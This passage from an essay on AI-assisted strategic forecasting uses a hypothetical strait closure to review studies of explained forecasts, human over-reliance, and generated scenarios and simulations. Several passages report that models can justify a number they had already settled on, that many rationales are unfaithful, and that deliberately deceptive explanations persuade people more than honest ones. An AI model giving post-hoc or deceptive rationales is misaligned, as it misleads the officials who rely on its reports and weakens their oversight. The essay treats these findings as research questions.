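Another approach is to calculate the number from parts the reader can see. The simplest version starts with a base rate. Suppose comparable straits closed in 6 of 150 recorded years, which is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. The system judges the current evidence six times as likely if a closure is coming as if one is not. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 24, or 20%. An official who thinks three of the six closures happened during wars unlike the present dispute can halve the base rate and get about 11%.

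A Bayesian network extends this to several connected events. It is a diagram in which arrows link events, with a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of the events that point to it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a very simple one, in which an early test succeeds or fails and the final outcome has a different probability in each case. For the strait, the early event could be the failure of talks on fishing rights, with a probability of 40%. If closure has a 44% chance when the talks fail and 4% when they succeed, the forecast is

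0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.20

This explanation shows what the forecast depends on and what should change it. If the talks fail, the forecast goes to 44% that day. The explanation doesn't necessarily show causes, though. If the talks would fail only because one state had already decided on a blockade, saving the talks would not keep the strait open.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the entries. An event with five possible yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Language models can fill in such tables, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that combining their estimates with data improved the results even when there was plenty of data. For the strait, there would be almost no data to correct a bad entry. The 44% could be a guess, which the network would show without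 making it more accurate.

Structure can also make forecasts less accurate. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts by people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. The networks were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't than a weighted average of the forecasts, adjusted away from 50%. Martin suspects that sorting continuous quantities into a few bins lost information. These networks combined people's forecasts and did not model the causes of events, so the result is only indirect evidence about how much accuracy a network for the strait would lose.

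Visible arithmetic guarantees only that the final number follows from the parts. If a model has in effect settled on 20% before it starts to reason, it can pick a base rate and a multiplier that produce 20%. The ministry could make this harder by asking for each part in a separate session that doesn't mention the final question. An official can also find mistakes much more easily in a written calculation than in prose. This matters because, according to Telling the Future, AI forecasters sometimes apply probability incorrectly, though their great advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates.

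### Human experts and scored records

Human experts also justify their conclusions after reaching them, and ministries don't ask a veteran diplomat to prove that her stated reasons produced her estimate. It is still reasonable to ask for that proof from a machine, even if people would do no better, because the ministry can test the machine in ways it can't test the diplomat, and the test costs a few dollars per forecast. Developers can wipe a bot's memory between runs, as the Hindustan Times notes, whereas the diplomat can't forget a cable to show how much it influenced her.

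A more serious objection is that a scored record makes explanations unnecessary. This is mostly right for an investor who bets on hundreds of similar takeovers, because unfaithful reasons do little harm if the probabilities hold up over many deals. But a good record doesn't show that the reasons are faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a test of twelve open models, judged 49.7% of their outputs unfaithful and found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness after accounting for the model and the task. A ministry should therefore assess a system's rationales separately from its accuracy, and should not dismiss an accurate system because its rationales are poor.

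The record helps less with a single unusual question. Mantic's bot finished eighth among more than 550 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, but nobody could have learned from that record that the bot's rationale on the military question lacked the one fact that settled it. The grain ministry also has to keep using its forecast after it arrives. If a cable reports that the fishing talks are failing, an official can give the cable to the system and ask for a new number, unless it is too secret to share with a commercial supplier. In that case she has to adjust the 20% herself, so she needs to know whether it already accounts for the possibility that the talks fail.

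## Whether explanations improve decisions

Officials can't look ahead to see whether the strait will close, but they can read the reasons that come with a forecast and look for mistakes. This is the main practical argument for explained forecasts:

1. An explanation helps people see when the system is wrong.
2. People who see that the system is wrong override it.
3. So people make better decisions with an explained forecast than with a bare one.

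Even if an explanation improves some decisions, it might also persuade people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have doubted, or to reject right ones, and these mistakes could cancel the improvement. Experimenters therefore count how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates equally, it has made people more likely to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling which are right.

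Ratings of explanations don't show whether the explanations improve decisions. In Lukassen and colleagues' study of explained electricity forecasts, language models rather than people rated the explanations, and nobody used the forecasts to make decisions.

### Do explanations expose errors?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each judged whether eight AI answers were correct, four of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, compared with 74% and 58% for those who also read an argument for each answer.

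Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade without informing. Their figures are slightly more favorable, because the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 6 points to 16. But each condition had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With samples that small, each gap is typically off by about 7 points, so the growth could easily be due to chance.

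A larger experiment found no improvement in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases from either census or school records. Participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, helped them. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

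Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off.

This task resembles forecasting more than answering an exam question does. The records list things like a student's study time and absences, and even someone who interprets them perfectly can't be sure whether the student passed. The explanation could only repeat facts that participants could already see and present them as evidence for one outcome. When the prediction was wrong, the explanation may not have contained a mistake that participants could find.

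Those explanations were at least honest attempts to support the AI's predictions. In a study with 589 participants, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations language models had written to deceive were more persuasive than honest ones. A reader who judges an explanation by how convincing it sounds could therefore do worse than one who ignores it.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

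Explanations seem to expose errors in some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with abstract visual puzzles and one with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

In one of the puzzle experiments, 27 students had to pick the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's choice and again after seeing an explanation, given either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that most affected that choice. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's choice and 48.8% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants got 33.7% of the puzzles right both before and after the explanation, so the explanation was no net help in catching the AI's errors. It did raise their average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81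 on a five-point scale.

The other two experiments had 20 students in each group. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. In the table, "probabilities" means participants saw the AI's probability for every possible answer.

| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
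| Visual | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(The 57.0% follows from the two rates beside it.)

On the logic questions, the AI's explanation was clearly the most useful kind of help, and only the group that read it scored higher than the AI's own 60%. On the visual puzzles, the explanation seems harmful, since people who read it corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, but this result is much less certain. The differences in error correction between the groups were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups in the table saw answers from different AI models, so one group's errors may have been harder to spot.

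An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers replaced it in August 2026 with a more cautious version, which concludes that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when they have the same form as the problem. A student who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check the passage, but someone who reads a description of a visual pattern first has to turn the words back into shapes, which takes effort. This is plausible, but the logic experiment also used a newer model, which may have written better explanations, and the researchers say they can't separate the causes. Images may pose the same problem in medicine. DHInsights' *When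 AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of doctors and laypeople judging skin lesions, in which explanations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations.

The strait forecast is partly like the logic questions, because its rationale discusses news reports and bulletins that an official can read. But the official can't learn from any bulletin whether the strait will close, while an LSAT passage contains everything needed to find the right answer.

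### Do people override the errors they could see?

Some people prefer not to look at the explanation. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played loan officers reviewing real applications for $10,000 loans. An AI rated each applicant's risk, and its explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had affected the rating. Participants often chose not to see it, especially when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. Chan's findings suggest that people avoid information that might complicate their decision or make them morally uncomfortable. An official whose minister has already promised to buy the reserve might choose not to read the rationale for similar reasons.

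People need a reason to make the effort to check an AI's answer. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked with a faulty AI. Small payments and immediate feedback made participants 19 percentage points more likely to overrule a wrong answer, while a 30-second time limit made them 12 points less likely to do so. An official who needs a figure for the minister by noon is under similar time pressure. How often people override errors therefore depends a good deal on their working conditions, and rewriting the AI's rationale will not change those.

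People can also suspect an error without managing to correct it. Even with the best explanations in the logic experiment, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. A correction counted only if the student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

### A field experiment with real proposals

Students and online volunteers may behave differently from people doing a real job. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations on 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. The proposals were entries to a 2024 MIT Solve competition on global health, and the evaluators decided which should advance to the next stage.

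In the experiment's three conditions, evaluators worked without AI, saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail verdict, or saw the verdict with a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that each evaluator worked under two of these conditions, assigned at random. It classifies 72 of the evaluators as experts (MIT Solve's employees, sponsors or reviewers) and the other 156 as community screeners.

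The AI's verdict had a large effect with or without reasons. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the consultancy Okoone, puts agreement with the AI at about 75% in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among evaluators who couldn't see the verdict. The researchers measured the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the judgments of four human experts.

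The versions differ on decision quality. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and that the rationale brought no improvement over the verdict alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the 2026 version as finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not", meaning that the verdict helped only when it came without the rationale.

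The harm came from rejections. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal and gave reasons, evaluators were especially likely to follow its recommendation, and they rejected more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. In the earlier version, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the application. The MIT Solve experts were no more resistant than the community screeners.

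Both accounts of decision quality could come from much the same data. If people who read the rationale decided slightly better than people without AI and slightly worse than people who saw only the verdict, small changes in the analysis could make either difference significant. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of the gap, so I would not put much weight on the claim that the rationale harmed decisions. The finding that it did not help is firmer, since it appears in both the 2025 and the 2026 versions.

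The quality measure is limited because it counts a rejection as "wrong" if four experts would not have made it, and nobody yet knows which of the projects will succeed. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give better verdicts and reasons.

### An assistant for forecasters

The most relevant evidence in favour of explanations comes from a forecasting study. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult. Some participants had an assistant instructed to advise like a superforecaster, others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and the control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

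People with either of the two stronger assistants, one good and one deliberately poor, were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, so the poor assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question with extreme results strongly affected this comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%, but the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

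This is good evidence that people forecast better with an AI's help, but it doesn't show that the reasons helped them. Both stronger assistants gave numbers as well as reasons, so participants could have improved by moving their estimates towards the AI's. The success of the poor assistant fits this explanation, since its reasoning was bad by design. Its numbers may still have been better than those most participants would have produced alone, or it may have supplied useful facts along with the bad reasoning.

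Today's models forecast much better than the 2024 models in that study, so their numerical forecasts should help an untrained forecaster more. It is harder to guess whether their explanations would add anything, because better models also write more convincing arguments for the forecasts they get wrong.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, which fits many of these results. According to SmarterArticles, they tested this in five studies, in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. They suggested that many earlier explanations had failed because they did not reduce the effort of checking.

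Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people answered questions about a text with an AI's help. They could check its answers by reading the text or by studying the AI's summary and explanation, which took about as much effort. Either check removes most of the benefit of using an AI, so it isn't surprising that people accepted the answers.

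A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that an official thinks there is a chance *e* that the forecast contains a serious mistake, and that a careful check has a chance *d* of finding it. Let *L* be what an undetected mistake would cost her and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worth her while if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a forecast has a 10% chance of containing a mistake (*e*), checking the rationale has a 50% chance of finding it (*d*), and a missed mistake would mean 40 hours of writing explanations to the minister, then checking saves her two hours on average. She will check a rationale if it takes one hour, but not if it takes three. Redoing the whole forecast might find 90% of mistakes, but that would save her only 3.6 hours on average, and it could take a week.

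An explanation can make her more or less willing to check. If it lists its sources and shows its arithmetic, the check is quicker and more likely to succeed. But an explanation that is merely fluent may lower her estimate of *e* without making mistakes any rarer. If that estimate falls from 10% to 4%, the check is worth only 0.8 hours to her, and she will skip even the one-hour check.

This accounts for several of the findings. Payments raise *L* and a timer raises *c*, and each had the expected effect on how often people overruled a faulty AI. Verbal explanations of a visual pattern are hard to check, which keeps *d* low. The same account also fits a result from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources and visible inconsistencies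 reduced reliance on wrong ones.

The formula also shows why the ministry shouldn't let each official decide whether to check a forecast. A wrong forecast might take up 40 hours of an official's time, but it could cost the country 80 million, so checks that aren't worthwhile for the official can be very worthwhile for the ministry. Chan draws a similar lesson from the loan officers, arguing that organisations can't leave the use of explanations to individual choice when the incentives favour ignoring them.

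Some parts of a strategic forecast are easy to check. An official can open the insurers' bulletin, confirm that the list of past closures has six entries, and compare the settling rule with the port authority's log. When three AI systems disagreed about whether a senior military leader had entered an election campaign, a single search could settle it. It is harder for the official to check whether the fishing dispute resembles the disputes that ended in closures, because she has to know the region, and with that knowledge she is close to making her own forecast.

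The difference between checking a forecast and redoing it matters more as forecasts become easier to produce. A ministry that requests forecasts for 50 risks could verify the key facts in each rationale in about an hour, or 50 hours in total. Redoing the forecasts at 40 hours each would take 2,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for one analyst.

### Asking for an estimate first

Many people recommend that users write down their own answer before they see the AI's. The ministry needs those answers for its records anyway, but it is less certain that writing them down improves the final decision.

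*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had 400 participants answer logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice came with one of three interventions meant to improve how people used it. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so people who rejected more bad advice must also have rejected more good advice. Because every participant answered alone first, the experiment can't show what difference answering first makes.

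*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an older study, gives some indirect support. It compared ordinary AI explanations with designs meant to make people stop and think, one of which asked for an initial decision before showing the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked the more effective ones less. The main comparison pooled the designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for an initial decision.

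Making an initial estimate could also lead people to reject a better forecast. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Relying on confidence in this way helps only if confident people are usually right. An official who has written "10%" in a memo that her colleagues have read may defend that number against a better forecast. The ministry could reduce that risk by keeping initial estimates private until someone scores them.

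### Giving reasons for and against

A rationale could include the best case against the forecast. Palod and colleagues tested this by showing a fifth of their participants arguments for and against the AI's answer. These participants accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, both better than the 60% and 54% for people who saw only the answer.

Short summaries of the AI's reasoning also improved on both counts, with people accepting 66% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, although the paper says only two-sided arguments did so. The advantage of two-sided arguments is also small. The difference between 54% and 47% is about as large as chance would typically produce with so few answers, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

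Two-sided arguments may also worsen the estimates of readers who already have good judgment. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was. Their ratings shifted when a language model supplied arguments for the answer, against it, or both, even though most people need no help with such questions. A veteran diplomat might similarly abandon a sound estimate after reading a well-written counterargument.

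Still, I think the ministry should ask for the opposing case, because it is easy to get and may include a fact that the official can check. She should treat an argument she can't check as a suggestion of where to look. Banal-Estañol (2026) registered a trial, *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?*, that should help separate the effect of facts from that of rhetoric. Some evaluators will see evidence from each proposal in impartial bullet points, some will see the same evidence in an argument, and some will see neither.

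### Showing the probability alone

A more drastic remedy is to drop the explanation and show only how likely the AI is to be right. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, this led to the highest accuracy on the visual puzzles, though not by a significant margin, and the lowest on the logic questions. One reason may be that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions.

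Probabilities seem to help much more when they are well calibrated. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of how people respond to an AI's stated confidence, found that well-calibrated scores improved accuracy by about 18% to 23%, compared with only about 2% for badly calibrated ones. People accepted wrong recommendations when the AI's stated confidence was high and rejected right ones when it was low.

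This remedy doesn't transfer directly to forecasts, because the probability in these tasks describes how far to trust an answer, while a forecast's probability is the answer. A ministry that deleted the rationale and kept the 20% would give its officials less information about how far to trust the number. The nearest equivalent would be to print the system's record on similar questions beside the 20%, such as how often events it gave a 15% to 25% chance have happened.

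### How far the results carry over to strategic forecasts

Experimenters usually make the AI wrong 40% or 50% of the time so that they have plenty of errors to study, and this choice can determine which kind of support looks best. If the students with the visual puzzles had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those who read explanations would have got 77.4% of the puzzles right (0.9 × 84.2% + 0.1 × 16.2%), and those who saw probabilities would have got 72.0%. Explanations would lead to more correct answers than probabilities once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more good answers to reject by mistake.

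Extra compliance with a persuasive rationale may therefore improve the forecasts of an official who gives a good system too little weight. But an equally persuasive rationale would sway her just as much on a question that the system handles badly. The system's scored record would be a better reason to rely on it more, since the record can differ from one kind of question to another.

Mistakes in a forecast are also harder to recognise than mistakes in an exam answer. A careful reader can find the flaw in a wrong answer to a logic question, but a forecast's rationale can be factually correct and sensibly argued and still support 20% when the right figure was 35%. The experiments with exam questions therefore probably overstate how much explanations can help readers judge the probability itself. They are a better guide to how much explanations help readers catch factual errors and misread rules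 in a forecast.

The evaluators at MIT Solve made about 13 decisions each, and a mistake had little consequence for them. The grain ministry has much better reasons to check, because it has one decision, 12 million at stake and several people who can read the rationale. But having several readers also makes it more likely that officials will assume someone else has checked.

The tendency to follow negative verdicts is especially hard to apply to the reserve. Okoone says the researchers link this tendency to the extra weight people give to bad news, and adds that a rejection preserves the status quo. Both factors favoured rejection when the evaluators judged proposals, but they conflict for the ministry, because bad news about the strait is a reason to buy the reserve, while the status quo is to have none.

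The ministry could use the fifty short questions in its forecasting record to test whether rationales help its own officials. Each official would write an estimate, see the system's number and then give a final estimate. The rationale would appear with the number on a random half of the questions, a different half for each official, so that every question was answered both with and without it. Ten officials would give 250 final estimates of each kind. That is too few to detect a small benefit, but it should be enough to show whether the rationales are making anyone's forecasts much worse.

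## Whether a generated scenario is evidence

In the ministry's three-page scenario, insurers withdraw their cover from ships using the strait. An official who reads this in the morning's shipping news should raise her estimate that the strait will close, but reading it in the scenario should not change her estimate, even if the wording is identical.

Information is evidence for an event if it is more probable when the event is coming than when it is not. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and it multiplies the odds, as the factor of six did in the base-rate calculation. Suppose that the official would see insurers withdraw with a probability of 0.7 if a closure is coming and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is 7, so the news changes the forecast from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 7 to 4, or about 64%. (This assumes that the system hadn't already read about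 the withdrawal when it gave the 20%.)

If insurers withdrawing their cover would raise the estimated probability of a closure, their keeping it must lower the estimate. Insurers keep their cover with a probability of 0.3 if a closure is coming and 0.9 if it is not. They are a third as likely to keep it when a closure is coming, so seeing them keep it lowers an estimate of 20% to about 8%.

The scenario gives the official no reason to change her 20% estimate that the strait will close. The ministry asked for a story in which it closes, and the system would have written one whether or not a closure was coming. The probability of getting the story is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A real system might fail to finish the story slightly more often when no closure is coming, but even success rates of 99% when one is coming and 97% when none is would raise the estimate only to 20.3%.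 The official can also ask for a story in which the strait stays open, which will probably read just as well and would be as good a reason to lower her estimate as the first story is to raise it.

She can still have a good reason to change her estimate after reading the scenario. Perhaps she considered only warships when she put the chance of closure at 10%, but under the ministry's settling rule the strait also counts as closed if traffic stops because nobody will insure the ships. If she thinks this adds 6 percentage points, she should move to 16%. She would be correcting an oversight, since the risk existed before she read about it. She has to base the 6 points on what she knows about shipping insurance, because the scenario would describe the insurers' withdrawal just as vividly if the true figure were 0.1 points.

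### Real reports in an invented story

Suppose the scenario mentions a genuine bulletin, published after the system made its forecast, in which an insurer withdraws its cover. The bulletin is evidence about the strait wherever the official finds it, but the rest of the scenario should not change what she believes.

However, a system writing a story that has to end in closure will use whichever reports point that way. Suppose ten insurers cover the strait and decide independently, each with the probabilities given above. If no closure is coming, the chance that at least one of them withdraws is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a closure is coming, at least one is almost certain to withdraw. For an official who learns only that the system found a withdrawal somewhere among the ten, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, which raises her estimate from 20% to 28% rather than to 64%. If she then learns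 that the other nine kept their cover, her estimate should fall far below 20%.

Real insurers watch one another, so these figures are only illustrative. But before she counts the report in the story as evidence, she should ask the system which reports it would have used in a story with the opposite ending.

### Stated probabilities and open endings

A probability from a forecasting system differs from a requested story because the system could have given another number. It is a kind of testimony, and its weight depends on the system's record. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions about rare disruptions, 40 of which happened. It gave 20% on 50 questions, and 10 of those disruptions happened. So it gave 20% in 10 of the 40 cases with a disruption (25%) and in 40 of the 960 cases without one (about 4%). A 20% forecast was therefore six times as likely in cases with a disruption, which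 is enough to raise the estimate of someone who knew only the 4% base rate to 20%.

A story can also contain a forecast if the request leaves the ending open. A model asked for a news report about the strait, dated a year from now, has to fill in whether the ships are sailing. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tried this in mid-2023 with versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. They asked about events of 2022, either directly or by requesting a scene in which a character recounts them as history.

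The models forecast better when telling stories than when asked directly. Asked directly, they often did worse than random guessing on the Academy Awards and refused to forecast inflation or unemployment. In the stories, GPT-4 named the right Best Actor in all 100 trials and the right Best Actress in 42, though it missed Best Picture. In another story, the chair of the US Federal Reserve recited the past year's inflation figures, which were close to what consumers had expected in surveys but less close to actual inflation. Adding the true news that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the figures less accurate, which is strange for a method that is supposed to bring out what a model knows.

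The 100 trials show how consistently GPT-4 gave an answer, but each award is one event and so provides only one test of accuracy. On the economic questions, the stories may have helped mainly by getting GPT-4 to answer when it would otherwise have refused.

A later, larger test mostly found the opposite. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models questions from Metaculus along with news articles. For the story version, she asked for a script in which two famous forecasters talk on the day the question resolves. She had to specify that the two were never wrong, because the models otherwise sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters sighed over a failed prediction. Given the same articles, most of the models forecast less accurately in the story version than when asked directly. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best direct forecaster,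 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, although one of the Chinese Qwen models improved slightly.

A model may produce a different kind of text when the request looks like fiction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) conjectured that models of the time mostly simulated altered versions of the present instead of predicting the future, and tentatively suggested that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. This is still a guess, and it concerns old models. Lu's result is reason enough for the ministry to ask for a probability directly instead of inferring one from a story.

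### Thirty-seven closures in a hundred simulations

Suppose the ministry has AI agents play the coastal states, the insurers and the shipping companies in 100 simulated crises, and 37 of them end in closure. The 37% figure describes how these models behave under these instructions, and is not a forecast for a real crisis. Running 10,000 simulations would reduce the sampling error from about 5 percentage points to 0.5, but the ministry still would not know how well the models' behaviour matches that of real governments.

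The prompt can determine much of what happens in a generated scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises between language models. In one simulation, the researchers told a model that its opponent wanted to overthrow its government, that defeat meant imprisonment or execution for its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". This is a sensible way to study how a model plays a desperate leader. But if many such games turned violent, we could not infer how often real leaders are that desperate, because the researchers wrote the desperation into the prompt.

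Small design choices matter too. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the results depended on which model the researchers used. The simulated players' aggressiveness also changed with whether the model wrote out a discussion between them or simply listed their moves. A ministry that got 37 closures from one design might therefore get 20 or 60 from another that looked equally reasonable. (The human experts are an imperfect standard as well, since they were also playing a game.)

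To turn such counts into forecasts, the ministry would have to run the same design on many real disputes and compare the counts with what happened. Suppose it found 100 disputes in which about 37% of the simulations ended in closure, and five of those disputes led to a real closure. A simulated rate of 37% would then mean a probability of about 5%. The simulation could still be useful if it gave lower counts for less dangerous disputes. But a test on past disputes could suffer from leakage, and new closures are too rare for a quick live test.

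Until then, the ministry can learn more by reading the simulations than by counting them. If 30 of the 37 simulated closures began when insurers withdrew, an official could ask real insurers what would make them withdraw. Their answer would be evidence, and without the simulations she might not have thought to ask.

### Five models with the same story

Suppose the ministry asks five models an open question about the greatest danger to its grain supply this year, and all five describe the closure of the strait. Each could have described a drought or an export ban instead, so the answers may carry some information. If each answer had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the answers were independent, the combined ratio would be 2⁵, or 32, and a prior probability of 20% would rise to 89%. If all five answers came from the same articles, they would count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, and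 the 20% would rise to 33%.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the start of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began after the models' training had ended. At 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave each model the news published up to then and asked it questions about what would come next.

On 27 February, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, with the American military build-up serving mainly to extract a deal. The strikes began the next day. The models then predicted negotiation under duress, and as the war spread and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, they shifted towards predicting a long war of attrition. Their agreement on 27 February was weak evidence for their forecast, because they had all worked from the same articles. Their later forecasts were more realistic,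 but by then the models could draw on reports of the war.

The model's account also depended on the question. On 27 February, when asked whether the United States would strike, Gemini 3.1 Flash described the build-up as genuine preparation for an intense campaign. When asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions and diplomacy, it called coercive diplomacy the most likely path and described the same forces as a standing threat. A planner who asked only one of these questions would have received a coherent account without learning that the model also produced a different one.

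Li and colleagues also collected probabilities on 42 questions whose answers they could check. Their score is 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so constant forecasts of 50% would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and scored 0.67 both on questions about the war's expansion and on questions about political signals. Li and colleagues infer that models follow economic chains of cause and effect more reliably than they read political intentions.

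This is plausible, but the economic group had only nine questions, and some were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The score also rewards overconfidence. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average gap of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average gap of 0.30. The researchers acknowledge that bold estimates can inflate the score and warn against treating their study as a benchmark. The study offers modest evidence that the models' probabilities contained information about the war, but nobody scored the details of the stories.

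One of those details would still interest the grain ministry. Claude Sonnet 4.6's output included the idea that insurers can effectively blockade the strait by cancelling their policies, even if it stays physically open. An official can check that idea against past cases where insurers withdrew cover, regardless of the model's score.

### What generated stories leave out

An unprompted warning is evidence of danger only if the model would have been less likely to give it in a safer world. Tests of generated narratives suggest that much of their subject matter comes from the models' default tendencies.

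Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, asked GPT-4 for stories about harm from generative AI, ten for each of ten broad themes. Of the ten stories about well-being, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. The model covered the full range only after the researchers gave it a list of 50 specific harms. The 234 people they surveyed found the resulting stories largely plausible. They would presumably have found many of the first set plausible too. Readers who judge stories one at a time can't see which kinds of harm the whole set leaves out.

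The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite each story as if a European transparency law were in force. Participants judged that the law helped in areas such as labour but did little for security. Barnett and colleagues present this as a cheap first step before real pilots, which seems fair. But GPT-4 wrote both the harm and the improvement, so the difference between the two versions shows what the model associates with such a law. The same applies when a ministry asks for one story with a grain reserve and one without.

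A more elaborate study used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants name the effects of a development, then the effects of those effects. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents do this 30 times for each of four products, from chatbot companions to an imagined app for arranging assisted death. A typical run produced 27 to 47 distinct risks, while groups of human experts working without AI came up with 7 to 17 per product.

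Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They classed 93% of the agents' risks, but far fewer of the humans' risks, as systemic, meaning that they could affect society at large. They also rated the humans' risks as less novel but more likely and more severe. The agents' instructions had asked for systemic consequences, so the 93% partly reflects those instructions. Different raters scored the two sets, which may explain some of the gap in likelihood. The ratings are opinions that nobody has checked against events.

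The set-up affected the balance of risks and benefits in the lists as well as their length. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were risks. The researchers therefore gave the agents attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, and the more enthusiastic agents produced more benefits. The mix of subjects hardly changed across 30 runs. Social effects dominated and environmental effects were almost absent, so a reader who treated repetition as confirmation would have concluded that the environment was safe.

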